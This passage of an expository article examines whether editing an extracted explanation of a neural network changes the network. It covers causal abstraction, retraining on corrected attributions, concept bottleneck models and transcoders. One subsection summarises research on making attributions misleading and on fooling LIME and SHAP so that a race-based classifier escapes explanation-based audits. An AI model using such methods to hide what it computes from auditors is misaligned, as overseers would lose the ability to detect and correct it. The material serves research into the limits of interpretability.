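# Does editing an extracted explanation change the behaviour of the network it describes?

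## What an extracted explanation is, and what it takes for an edit to reach the network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the network's outputs are good enough, and the weights then stay fixed unless somebody trains or edits the network again. Nobody writes down the rules by which such a network approves a loan or finishes a sentence, and reading a list of several billion weights doesn't reveal them. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to describe networks in a form people can read, such as a set of rules, a graph of concepts, a paragraph of English, or a claim that a certain fact sits in a certain layer. An *extracted explanation* is a description of this kind, which an interpretability method produces from a trained network and which exists separately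 from the network's weights.

Editing an extracted description can change the network only if something connects the two, and many descriptions have no such connection until somebody builds one. Someone who wants a lending network to stop using postcodes might delete the postcode rule from the rules extracted from it, but without a connection, the deletion leaves the network unchanged.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

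A network computes in layers. Each layer receives a vector of numbers, combines the entries according to its weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The vector that a layer computes for one input is an *activation*, and each entry is the value of one neuron. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations are computed again for each input. Engineers can change either. *Steering* changes activations while the network runs and leaves the weights alone, so its effect ends when the steering ends. *Model editing* makes a small, permanent change to the weights, meant to alter one behaviour or one fact.

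Most language models are transformers, a type of network that reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the *residual stream*. At any layer this vector encodes everything the model has computed about the token so far, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it. Two kinds of sublayer write to the stream: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to what is already there. In the notation of Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, the stream after layer $l$ is

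$$h^{(l)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right),$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector and $a^{(k)}$ and $m^{(k)}$ are the outputs of attention and MLP at layer $k$. For editing, the important thing is that this is a sum. A vector that an experimenter adds at layer 5 stays in the stream for every later layer to read, and those layers respond to it with weights that nobody has changed. They may amplify the addition, or write something that cancels it.

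### Kinds of explanation

A *surrogate* is an extracted explanation that can run on inputs. The usual way to build one is to run many inputs through the network, record the outputs, and fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the record. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), surrogates are appealing because a user can reason directly with them instead of querying the original network. A *replacement model* is a surrogate that replaces some of the network's internal parts with more readable ones.

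Feature dictionaries work on activations. Single neurons are hard to read, and the common account of why, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents far more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. A *feature* in this sense is a direction in activation space that an interpretability method has isolated and given a meaning, for instance "refusing a request". The standard tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, define its two halves with matrices. Feature by feature, they come to

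$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_i.$$

The first formula encodes the activation as a much longer list of numbers, one per feature. The learned weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ and offset $b_i$ detect feature $i$, and the function $\sigma$ sets weak results to zero. The second formula decodes the list by rebuilding the activation as a fixed vector $\mathbf{c}$ plus a weighted sum of directions, where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its strength. Training minimises the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty on the number of active features. He and colleagues studied three Qwen3 language models. For the smallest, they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time.

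Because the decoder is linear, raising $f_i$ by $\delta$ moves the rebuilt activation by $\delta\mathbf{w}_i$. An experimenter can make the corresponding edit to the network by adding that same vector to the real activation. But the rebuilt activation is an approximation, and even if it is close to the real one at the SAE's layer, the network may behave differently when one replaces the other. He and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream and the MLP outputs captured a substantial share of the variation in activations throughout the network. Yet when they ran the model with rebuilt activations, performance recovered markedly less well in layers 2 to 4 than in the first two layers.

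The remaining kinds of explanation cannot be run. A written description is a sentence about what a feature responds to, or a paragraph about how a model reaches its answers. A claim about location is that particular weights store a particular fact. Editing either one yields no prediction until someone works out what the changed version implies, though a claim about location does specify which weights to edit.

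### The edited tree and the unedited network

A tree fitted to a network is stored in a separate file, so deleting a branch of the tree does not change the network.

The owner can then replace the network with the edited surrogate. The edit takes effect immediately, but the network's predictive advantage may be lost. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found on regression tasks that surrogates with high fidelity to a network could fail to recover its predictive gains over simpler models. In several cases they did worse than linear models trained directly on the data. Hybrid designs keep the network for some cases and use rules for the others. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes one in which training produces both a rule set and the region of cases the rules will handle. Transparency is the fraction of cases in that region, and an edit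 to the rules affects only those cases.

The alternative is a *transfer step*, a procedure that turns an edit of the explanation into a change to the network's activations or weights. Retraining the network on the edited tree's decisions would be one such step, and adding $\delta\mathbf{w}_i$ to the residual stream is another. A transfer step doesn't guarantee that the network will respond as the edited explanation predicts, so the response has to be tested.

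An invented example shows what to count in such a test. A lender uses a network to approve or refuse loans, and an analyst fits a decision tree to it. The tree and the network agree on 960 of 1,000 test applicants. The analyst deletes the tree's postcode rule, which flips 120 of the tree's decisions and none of the network's. The lender's engineers then try to carry the edit over to the network. This flips 90 of the network's decisions, including 60 of the 120 that the edited tree predicted would flip.

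| | Network's decision flips | Network's decision stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tree's decision flips** | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| **Tree's decision stays** | 30 | 850 | 880 |
| **Total** | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Of the 120 predicted changes, 60 (50%) occurred. Another 30 changes were *off-target*, meaning that the edited explanation did not predict them, and these made up 33% of the 90 changes that occurred. *Locality* is the degree to which an edit leaves behaviour outside its target unchanged. The engineers did rather well by that measure, since 850 of the 880 applicants whom the edit should not have affected (about 97%) kept their decision. The remaining 30 are the same off-target cases, so the fault looks serious when compared with the 90 changes but minor when compared with the 880 applicants.

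Overall agreement is an even worse measure of whether the edit reached the network. The edited tree and the edited network agree on between 870 and 950 of the 1,000 applicants, depending on which 40 applicants they disagreed on before the edit. Agreement could therefore be as high as 95% even though half of the intended effect is missing.

### Two routes that must agree

There are two ways to get from an unedited network to a description of an edited one. One can edit the explanation and read off its prediction, or edit the network and then explain what it does. The edit has worked if both routes end in the same place. Causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model is a true simplification of a detailed one, puts this into an equation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as

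$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the low-level model (the network) and $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level model (the explanation). An intervention $i$ changes the network, $\omega$ translates it into the matching change to the explanation, and $\tau$ translates the network's internal state into the explanation's terms. The left side of the equation is the result of editing the network, running it and translating the resulting state. The right side is the result of making the translated edit in the explanation and running that. The equation has to hold for every intervention in an agreed set. Interventions range from holding one variable at a fixed value to replacing the function that computes it, and a change of weights is of the latter kind.

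The translation $\omega$ runs from the network to the explanation, so applying an edit to the network means working backwards to find a network change that $\omega$ translates into that edit. Under the definition, at least one such change exists for every permitted edit. The transfer step is meant to find one.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example. The explanation is a circuit with four binary inputs. An intermediate variable $B_1$ is 1 when the first two inputs match, $B_2$ is 1 when the last two match, and the output $C$ is 1 when $B_1$ and $B_2$ match. The network has four inputs, two layers of four neurons each and one output neuron. The first two neurons of its first layer hold equal values exactly when the first two inputs match, so this pair represents $B_1$. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the circuit and the network both output 0. Geiger and colleagues then run the network on a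 second input, (1, 1, 0, 0), and copy the values of the $B_1$ pair from that run into the first. The equivalent edit to the circuit sets $B_1$ to 1, which makes $C = 1$, and the network's output also changes to 1.

This operation is an *interchange intervention*. The experimenter runs the network on a base input while fixing some internal variables at the values they take on a different input, the source. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use it to define a score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of such swaps after which the explanation and the network give the same output. The test is demanding because inputs can be combined in many ways. Their example, a matching task with three shapes in four positions, has 81 ordinary inputs but 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 of a base with two. They built a network by hand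 that agrees with its explanation on all of them.

Interchange interventions impose only values that the network produces on some input. This keeps the test realistic but limits how useful a good score is to an editor. Deleting a rule, or pushing a feature far beyond its normal strength, may put the network into a state that no input causes, and even a perfect interchange score gives no assurance that the explanation still holds there.

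For causal graphs, the agreement of the two routes is a theorem. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, considers systems of equations and their dependency graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first alone can change the second. Holding a variable at a constant cuts it off from its causes. The graphical counterpart, graph surgery, deletes every arrow that enters the variable. Makhija proved, with a proof checked in the Lean system, that the order makes no difference:

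$$\mathrm{Graph}(F^{\iota}) = \mathrm{Surg}(\mathrm{Graph}(F), T_{\iota}).$$

The left side intervenes on the equations $F$ and then extracts the graph. The right side extracts the graph and then performs surgery on the target variables $T_\iota$. If someone supplies the graph rather than deriving it from the equations, the two orders agree for every intervention if and only if the graph has an arrow for each real dependency and no others. Suppose it has one extra arrow, $A \to B$, although the equation for $B$ ignores $A$. Any intervention that does not target $B$ leaves this arrow in the edited graph, but the graph extracted from the edited equations does not have it, so the two orders disagree.

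The theorem supports editing less than it may seem to. It covers which dependencies remain after surgery but does not cover values, so the resulting graph is the same whether $A$ is set to 0 or 1. It also assumes that the supplied graph includes every real dependency, whereas graphs meant for human readers usually omit the weaker ones. Even when the graph is exact, an edit may have no effect. In one of Makhija's examples, $B$ copies $A$, and $Y$ is 1 only when $A$ and $B$ differ. The graph correctly shows $A$ as a cause of $Y$, yet setting $A$ to either value leaves $Y$ at 0.

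### Observational and interventional faithfulness

*Observational faithfulness* is agreement between the explanation and the network on ordinary inputs, with nothing edited. The lender's 960 out of 1,000 is a measure of this. *Interventional faithfulness* is agreement between what an edited explanation predicts and what the correspondingly edited network does. Eshbaugh notes that researchers commonly score surrogates on their fidelity to a network's predictions, which is observational faithfulness. In the framework of *Causal Abstraction*, observational faithfulness is the special case where the edit changes nothing, because an interchange intervention has no effect when base and source are the same input, and the score reduces to ordinary input-output accuracy.

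A perfect result in that special case does not guarantee one in the others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves this with a simple example. A system copies an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes $A$ and $B$, and outputs $Y = 1$ if either node is 1, so $Y$ always equals $X$. A researcher proposes that the system works through $A$ alone, and tests this by holding $B$ at 0. The output still equals $X$ for every input, as the proposal predicts. But if the researcher holds $B$ at 1 instead, the system always outputs 1, while the proposal still predicts $Y = X$, which is wrong when $X$ is 0.

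The lender's problem also occurs in the same toy system. If we delete $A$ by holding it at 0, "$A$ alone" predicts that the output will be 0 from then on. In the system itself, the output does not change, because $B$ still carries the input.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out "$B$ alone", which is just as simple and fits just as well. If the test also includes interventions on $A$ and $B$, only the explanation that names both nodes remains consistent with the results. The interventions to add are obvious in a system of two nodes, but in a large network the redundant pathways may depend on context. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right interventions as an open problem, citing exhaustive studies of toy models that found many incompatible explanations for one network.

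Real models show a related gap. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models in pairs on yes-or-no reading questions and measured how much of the variation in one model's answers the other accounted for. The median was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for how the answers shifted when the experimenters removed a sentence from the prompt. Neither model in a pair is an explanation of the other, so these figures give little indication of how far any particular surrogate will fall short. Some of the gap also exists because models easily agree on the right answer. The gap narrows once the comparison takes the correct answer into account, and it reverses on questions that both models get right.

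Some researchers now ask for more than observational agreement. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies networks that predict from tables of data, sets four criteria for a faithful surrogate. Three are observational: a correlation of at least 0.85 between predicted probabilities, average accuracy within 3 percentage points, and a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.8 on individual decisions. The fourth requires the surrogate to keep matching the model after an intervention that preserves only the components the surrogate names. This is an advance on fidelity alone, but "$A$ alone" would still pass, because the intervention would switch off $B$, just as the researcher did in the toy example.

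### Fixing the translation beforehand

The agreement condition depends on the translations $\tau$ and $\omega$, which researchers have to choose. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be any function, however complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. With flexible enough translations, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, for the task of picking out the indirect object of a sentence. Such models cannot perform this task, so the score came from the translations. Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear translations, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, which may not hold everywhere.

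There is similar freedom in deciding which action counts as which edit. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) opens with a dialogue in which Sofia is sure that $A$ causes $B$ and predicts what will happen if Omar intervenes on $B$. Omar does something that sets $B$ to 5 and finds that $A$ has changed too. Sofia answers that he must have intervened on $A$ as well, and has him try again until the result fits her prediction. If "intervention" is defined this way, every causal model that fits the ordinary data is automatically right about interventions, so no experiment can refute it.

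The lender's engineers could reason as Sofia does. They might say that the 30 off-target flips only prove that they failed to carry the deletion of the postcode rule over to the network and made some other edit by mistake, so the tree is still a good explanation. To rule out this defence, they would have to specify before the test which change of weights or activations counts as deleting the rule, and then accept the 50% as a result about the tree.

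## Carrying an edit back by retraining: rules, input attributions and concept layers

The oldest way to carry an edit back to the network is retraining. A person corrects the explanation, and an optimiser adjusts the weights until the network matches the corrected explanation or the mismatch stops shrinking. How well this works depends on how closely the explanation is tied to the weights.

### Rules compiled into weights

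In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik built KBANN, a system that inserts rules into a neural network and extracts rules from it. KBANN starts from if-then rules written by an expert. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik give each final conclusion an output unit, each supporting fact an input unit and each intermediate conclusion a hidden unit, and add a weighted link wherever one depends on another. Before training, the network classifies every case as the rules do.

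Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold (the bias) and passes the result through a function that is near 1 for clearly positive numbers and near 0 for clearly negative ones. Suppose a lender refuses applicants who have a low income, a large debt and a listed postcode. A weight of 4 on each condition and a bias of 10 express this rule. Three true conditions give 12 − 10 = 2 and an output of 0.88, while two give 8 − 10 = −2 and an output of 0.12. To delete the postcode condition, an engineer sets its weight to 0 and lowers the bias to 6, so that the other two conditions are enough for a refusal. At this stage, an edit to the rule corresponds exactly to a change in the weights and bias.

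Training then makes the network correspond less closely to the rules. KBANN adds links of weight zero between neighbouring levels of units, changes all the weights by small random amounts, and trains the network on classified examples. This training was meant to correct rules that the expert had got partly wrong. On two problems from molecular biology, the trained networks classified new cases better than systems that learned from examples alone, and better than systems that revised the rules directly. But the procedure does not hold the postcode weight at zero, so training can bring back a deleted postcode rule if past decisions in the training data followed postcodes.

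To extract rules from the trained network, Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, group the links into a unit by similar weight, set each link's weight to its group's average, and drop the groups that don't affect whether the unit is active. They then retrain the biases and read off rules of the form "if M of these N conditions hold". If training had lowered the bias of the lender's original unit from 10 to 6, the extracted rule would refuse anyone who meets two of the three conditions.

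The extracted rules came close to the networks' accuracy. However, the method assumes that training has not changed what each unit stands for. Towell and Shavlik found that this is usually true, but perhaps not in general. The method also leaves out low-weight links, which together can change an output. An engineer who extracts rules, edits one and compiles a new network from the rules would lose the effect of those links, and so cause off-target changes before retraining begins.

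*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) uses TREPAN to fit surrogate trees to trained networks. TREPAN has no method for carrying an edit from a tree back to its network. The trees matched their networks closely, but none of their branches corresponds to particular weights. Retraining a network on an edited tree's decisions would also teach it every mistake the tree makes elsewhere.

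### Training on corrected attributions

An attribution scores how much each input feature mattered to one prediction. One of the simplest is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes very slightly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have a person mark the features that ought not to matter, and then train the network to minimise

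$$L = \sum_{n,k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary classification error, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives that class. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person has marked feature $d$ as irrelevant to example $n$ and 0 otherwise, so only the gradients of marked features contribute. The last term keeps the weights $\theta_i$ small.

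Ross and colleagues first tried this on tiny images whose class could be identified by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and three pixels in the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary training always produced a network that used the corners, but penalising the gradients at the corner pixels made the network use the top row instead. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, though 50 were enough if every training batch included some.

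A harder test used handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same design trained and tested on clean digits. Penalising the patch gradients during training raised the score to the clean-digit level. Because the test changes the patches rather than only re-examining the gradients, this is good evidence that the network's behaviour changed.

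The penalty does not guarantee this, because a gradient describes only the response to very small changes. Suppose a lender codes a postcode as $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, and the network's score contains the term $3p^2 - 2p^3$. The slope of this term is $6p - 6p^2$, which is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero for every applicant. But changing $p$ from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) proved for one family of statistical models that making the function flat at the training points makes it insensitive elsewhere only if it is very smooth. Forcing a network to be that smooth can reduce its accuracy. They instead varied the marked features during training and penalised the worst resulting error. They also made the digit test harder by letting the patch and the digit swap places. On this harder test, accuracy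 on the worst-recognised digit was 10.5% with ordinary training, 46.2% with the gradient penalty, 51.4% with the worst-case variations and 95.8% with both.

They also trained networks to tell cancerous from harmless skin lesions. Half of the harmless images contained a coloured patch, which ordinary networks used as a shortcut. The table gives accuracy in percent for each group of images.

| Training | Harmless, no patch | Harmless, patch | Cancerous |
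|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 |
| Gradient penalty on the patch | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 |
| Gradient penalty and worst-case variations | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 |

The networks had tended to call harmless lesions without a patch cancerous, and the correction reduced this error, as intended. But both corrected networks also missed more cancers, a serious off-target change.

### Changing the explanation and keeping the behaviour

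A penalty on explanations can also be used to make them misleading. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned image classifiers with a penalty on their heatmaps, which are attributions drawn over the picture. The heatmaps changed radically while accuracy hardly fell. The loss was much like that of Ross and colleagues, with one term for right answers and one for the explanation. Training can reduce such a loss by changing the attribution while the network still uses the same features, so a clean attribution afterwards is weak evidence that the network has stopped using a feature.

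Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, got a similar result without changing a classifier's weights. LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by altering the input many times and observing the output. Many of the altered inputs don't resemble real data, so Slack and colleagues used a detector to send inputs that looked like real criminal-justice records to a classifier that decided by race, and the rest to a harmless one. The explanations could then point to an innocuous feature while decisions on realistic records still depended on race.

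### Layers of named concepts

These tricks work because the explanation sits outside the computation that produces the answer, whereas in a concept bottleneck model it is part of that computation. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the network into two parts, $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The first part, $g$, turns the input into scores for concepts that people have named and labelled in the training data, and the second part, $f$, predicts the answer from those scores alone. Overwriting a score at test time is a kind of steering, and the retraining is done beforehand so that the network responds sensibly to the overwrite.

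A hypothetical model grades arthritis from a knee X-ray as 1.0 × (bone spur) + 1.5 × (narrow joint). For one X-ray, it scores bone spur at 0.9 and narrow joint at 0.8, so the grade is 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1. A radiologist sees that the "spur" is an artefact of the image and sets its score to 0. The grade falls to 1.2, as the explanation predicts.

Koh and colleagues tested such corrections on real knee X-rays, with ten concepts and grades from 0 to 3. Replacing two concept scores with a radiologist's readings cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in one model trained with too little weight on learning the concepts, replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the error. A linear $f$ also responded less well to corrections than a non-linear one, although the two were about equally accurate before any intervention. Concept accuracy measures observational faithfulness,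 and here it did not predict interventional faithfulness.

Part of the problem is that $f$ often trains on $g$'s predictions but later receives true concept values. Suppose $g$ outputs 0.6 for knees without spurs and 0.9 for knees with them. Then $f$ can learn to compute $(\hat{c} - 0.6)/0.3$, which correctly gives 0 and 1. When a radiologist corrects 0.6 to the true value of 0, $f$ computes −2 instead of 0. Koh and colleagues found that corrections worked best when $f$ had trained on true concept values from the start, although accuracy without corrections was somewhat lower.

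### Leakage and corrections that do harm

A concept score can also carry information unrelated to its concept, which is called *leakage*. If the "black wings" score is 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for another, $f$ can distinguish the two even though both have black wings. Overwriting both scores with 1 removes this difference. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best accuracy possible with the true concepts.

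Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that correcting concepts raised the average error on a dataset of skin disease images, whichever concepts they corrected first, unless $f$ had trained on true values. They suspected that the dataset had too few concepts and that the models had compensated by leaking. With every concept corrected, about 29% of the diagnoses were still wrong, whereas full correction brought the error to zero on a standard set of bird photographs.

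The bird result is less reassuring than it looks because of how the concepts are labelled. Researchers commonly clean this dataset by giving all birds of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. Most of the black terns pictured have black underparts, but some have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that a model trained on the cleaned labels could misclassify a white-bellied tern when it predicted the colour correctly, and that editing the colour helped only if it was changed to black. Researchers also commonly enter 0 for any body part hidden from view. On photographs where the model already had every concept right, "corrections" that followed this practice increased the error more than sevenfold.

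One way to reduce leakage is to give $f$ only yes-or-no concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such models start with much lower accuracy and gain little from the first few corrections. With the paper's own method, which penalises surplus information during training, accuracy rose with each group of concepts corrected.

### Paths around the bottleneck

Other designs allow for an incomplete concept list by giving $f$ a second input, a residual path that carries information from the input around the concepts. Builders of post-hoc bottlenecks translate a trained network's activations into concept scores and fit a new $f$ to those scores. They often include a residual path, which can recover the accuracy lost in this process.

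In the knee model, such a path weakens the effect of an edit. Suppose the weight on "bone spur" is only 0.2, and a residual unit with weight 0.8 also detects spurs, with a value of 0.9. The grade is 0.18 + 1.2 + 0.72 = 2.1, the same as before. But when the radiologist sets "bone spur" to 0, the grade falls by only 0.18, to 1.92, which is a fifth of the earlier drop. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a side channel prevents clean intervention on a single concept. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) likewise found that image classifiers that concentrated more of their evidence in the concept layer gained more from correct edits and lost more from wrong ones.

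Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that leakage is worth having if training prepares the model for edits. The paper proposes adding a second loss that measures the model's error after every concept is overwritten with its true value. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy, while one with 500 extra unlabelled units and the new loss reached 73.3% and responded well to corrections. Some leaky models trained without the loss hardly responded to corrections.

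But people seldom correct every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained bird classifiers with 50 concepts and a residual path, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Models trained with the loss for full correction did slightly better once every concept was corrected, but in 91.2% of the orders their predictions were at some point worse than with no correction at all. Adding a loss that penalises any single correction that increases the error cut that share to 51.4% and made the worst setbacks about 93% smaller, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

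Verghese and colleagues also proved that a correction can do arbitrarily large damage even when the residual path holds almost exactly the information that the concepts lack and each concept's information is stored separately. The correction changes the concept but not the residual, so $f$ may receive a combination that did not occur in training.

### Concept layers in generative models

Recent work has added concept layers to much larger models. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) studied SAEs on models that process both images and text. They found that most SAE features were hard to interpret, hard to steer with, or both, and that the concepts users wanted were often missing. They removed the least useful features and added a small bottleneck for concepts that the user chooses, which improved their measure of steerability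 by 14.5%.

Steerling is a language model with the bottleneck built in. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a version with more than a hundred thousand concepts and a goal of millions. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which tried to correct the 8.4-billion-parameter Steerling-8B on clinical triage, counts 33,732 supervised medical concepts in that model. A user can replace the predicted strength of any of these concepts with a chosen value, but nobody will check tens of thousands of them for each answer, so nearly every correction will be partial. Verghese and colleagues found most of the remaining harm in partial corrections, though they used small models and bird photographs, and a language model may respond differently.

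## Editing a replacement model and testing the result in the original

A replacement model leaves the original network unchanged, unlike concept layers, which become part of the network that produces the answers. Researchers use the replacement model to predict the effect of an edit, then make the corresponding change to the original network's activations and compare the result with the prediction.

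### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in a network but not how the network computed them. A *transcoder* reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, write it as

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \mathbf{h}' = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}.$$

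Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the MLP's input, $\mathbf{z}$ is a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and $\mathbf{h}'$ is the predicted output. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's output vector. To edit a feature, an experimenter changes its entry in $\mathbf{z}$ to get $\mathbf{z}'$, then adds $W_{dec}(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})$ to the real MLP's output. Adding only the difference keeps the transcoder's errors in predicting the unedited output from entering the network.

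Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{enc}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{dec}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

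The first formula turns the residual stream $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ into feature strengths. JumpReLU sets anything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The second formula predicts the MLP output at layer $\ell$ by adding up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write there. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}-\mathbf{y}^{\ell}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W^{\ell}_{dec,i}\rVert\,a^{\ell}_i\right),$$

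where $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output. The second term penalises active features, and since tanh levels off at 1, it comes close to counting them.

The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a relative error of about 11.5%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter model would take roughly 210 hours on one H100 data-centre graphics chip.

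A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives shorter explanations because each of its features can write to many layers. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT collapsed this chain into features at layer 1. But the original model may really contain the chain, and if it does, an edit halfway along it has no counterpart in the CLT's explanation.

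### An exact match by construction

The obvious test of a CLT is to run the model with the CLT in place of every MLP. When this was done with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, small errors at one layer change the input to the next, so the CLT receives activations unlike those it was trained on.

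For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model*, which applies to one prompt only. They first run the original model on the prompt and record what happens inside it. Then they replace each MLP with the CLT's features. They freeze the attention patterns, the numbers that set how much each token takes from each earlier token, at their recorded values. They do the same with normalisation, the step that divides the residual stream by its overall size before a sublayer reads it. With both frozen, the route from one feature to the input of another consists only of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. Finally, at every layer and token they add a constant error term,

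$$\mathbf{e}^{\ell} = \mathbf{y}^{\ell}_{p} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}_{p},$$

the difference between the real and the predicted MLP output on this prompt $p$. All activations and outputs now match the original exactly.

Any transcoder would pass this test, even one that always output zero, because the error term would then contain the whole MLP output. The match is therefore no evidence that the replacement predicts the effects of edits. Suppose that an MLP really computes $5a$ from a feature strength $a$, that the transcoder has learned $3a$, and that $a = 1$ on this prompt. The error term is 2, so the network and the replacement both give 5. But if we set $a$ to 0, the network gives 0 while the replacement predicts 2, since its error term does not depend on $a$. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point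 and becomes less accurate as the input moves away from that point.

The *attribution graph* represents this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible next tokens. An edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has the value $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the strength of the source multiplied by a fixed weight, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. Researchers can predict the effect of an edit from these sums. For example, if a feature with a threshold of 2 receives 3 from one source and 1 from everything else, deleting that source leaves it with 1, and it switches off. Complete graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune them. With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

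### From the graph to the original model

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote the word "Austin". If the model works in these two steps, replacing Texas with California should change the answer to California's capital. The researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, and the answer changed to Sacramento. The replacement should not have had this effect if the model had gone straight from Dallas to Austin.

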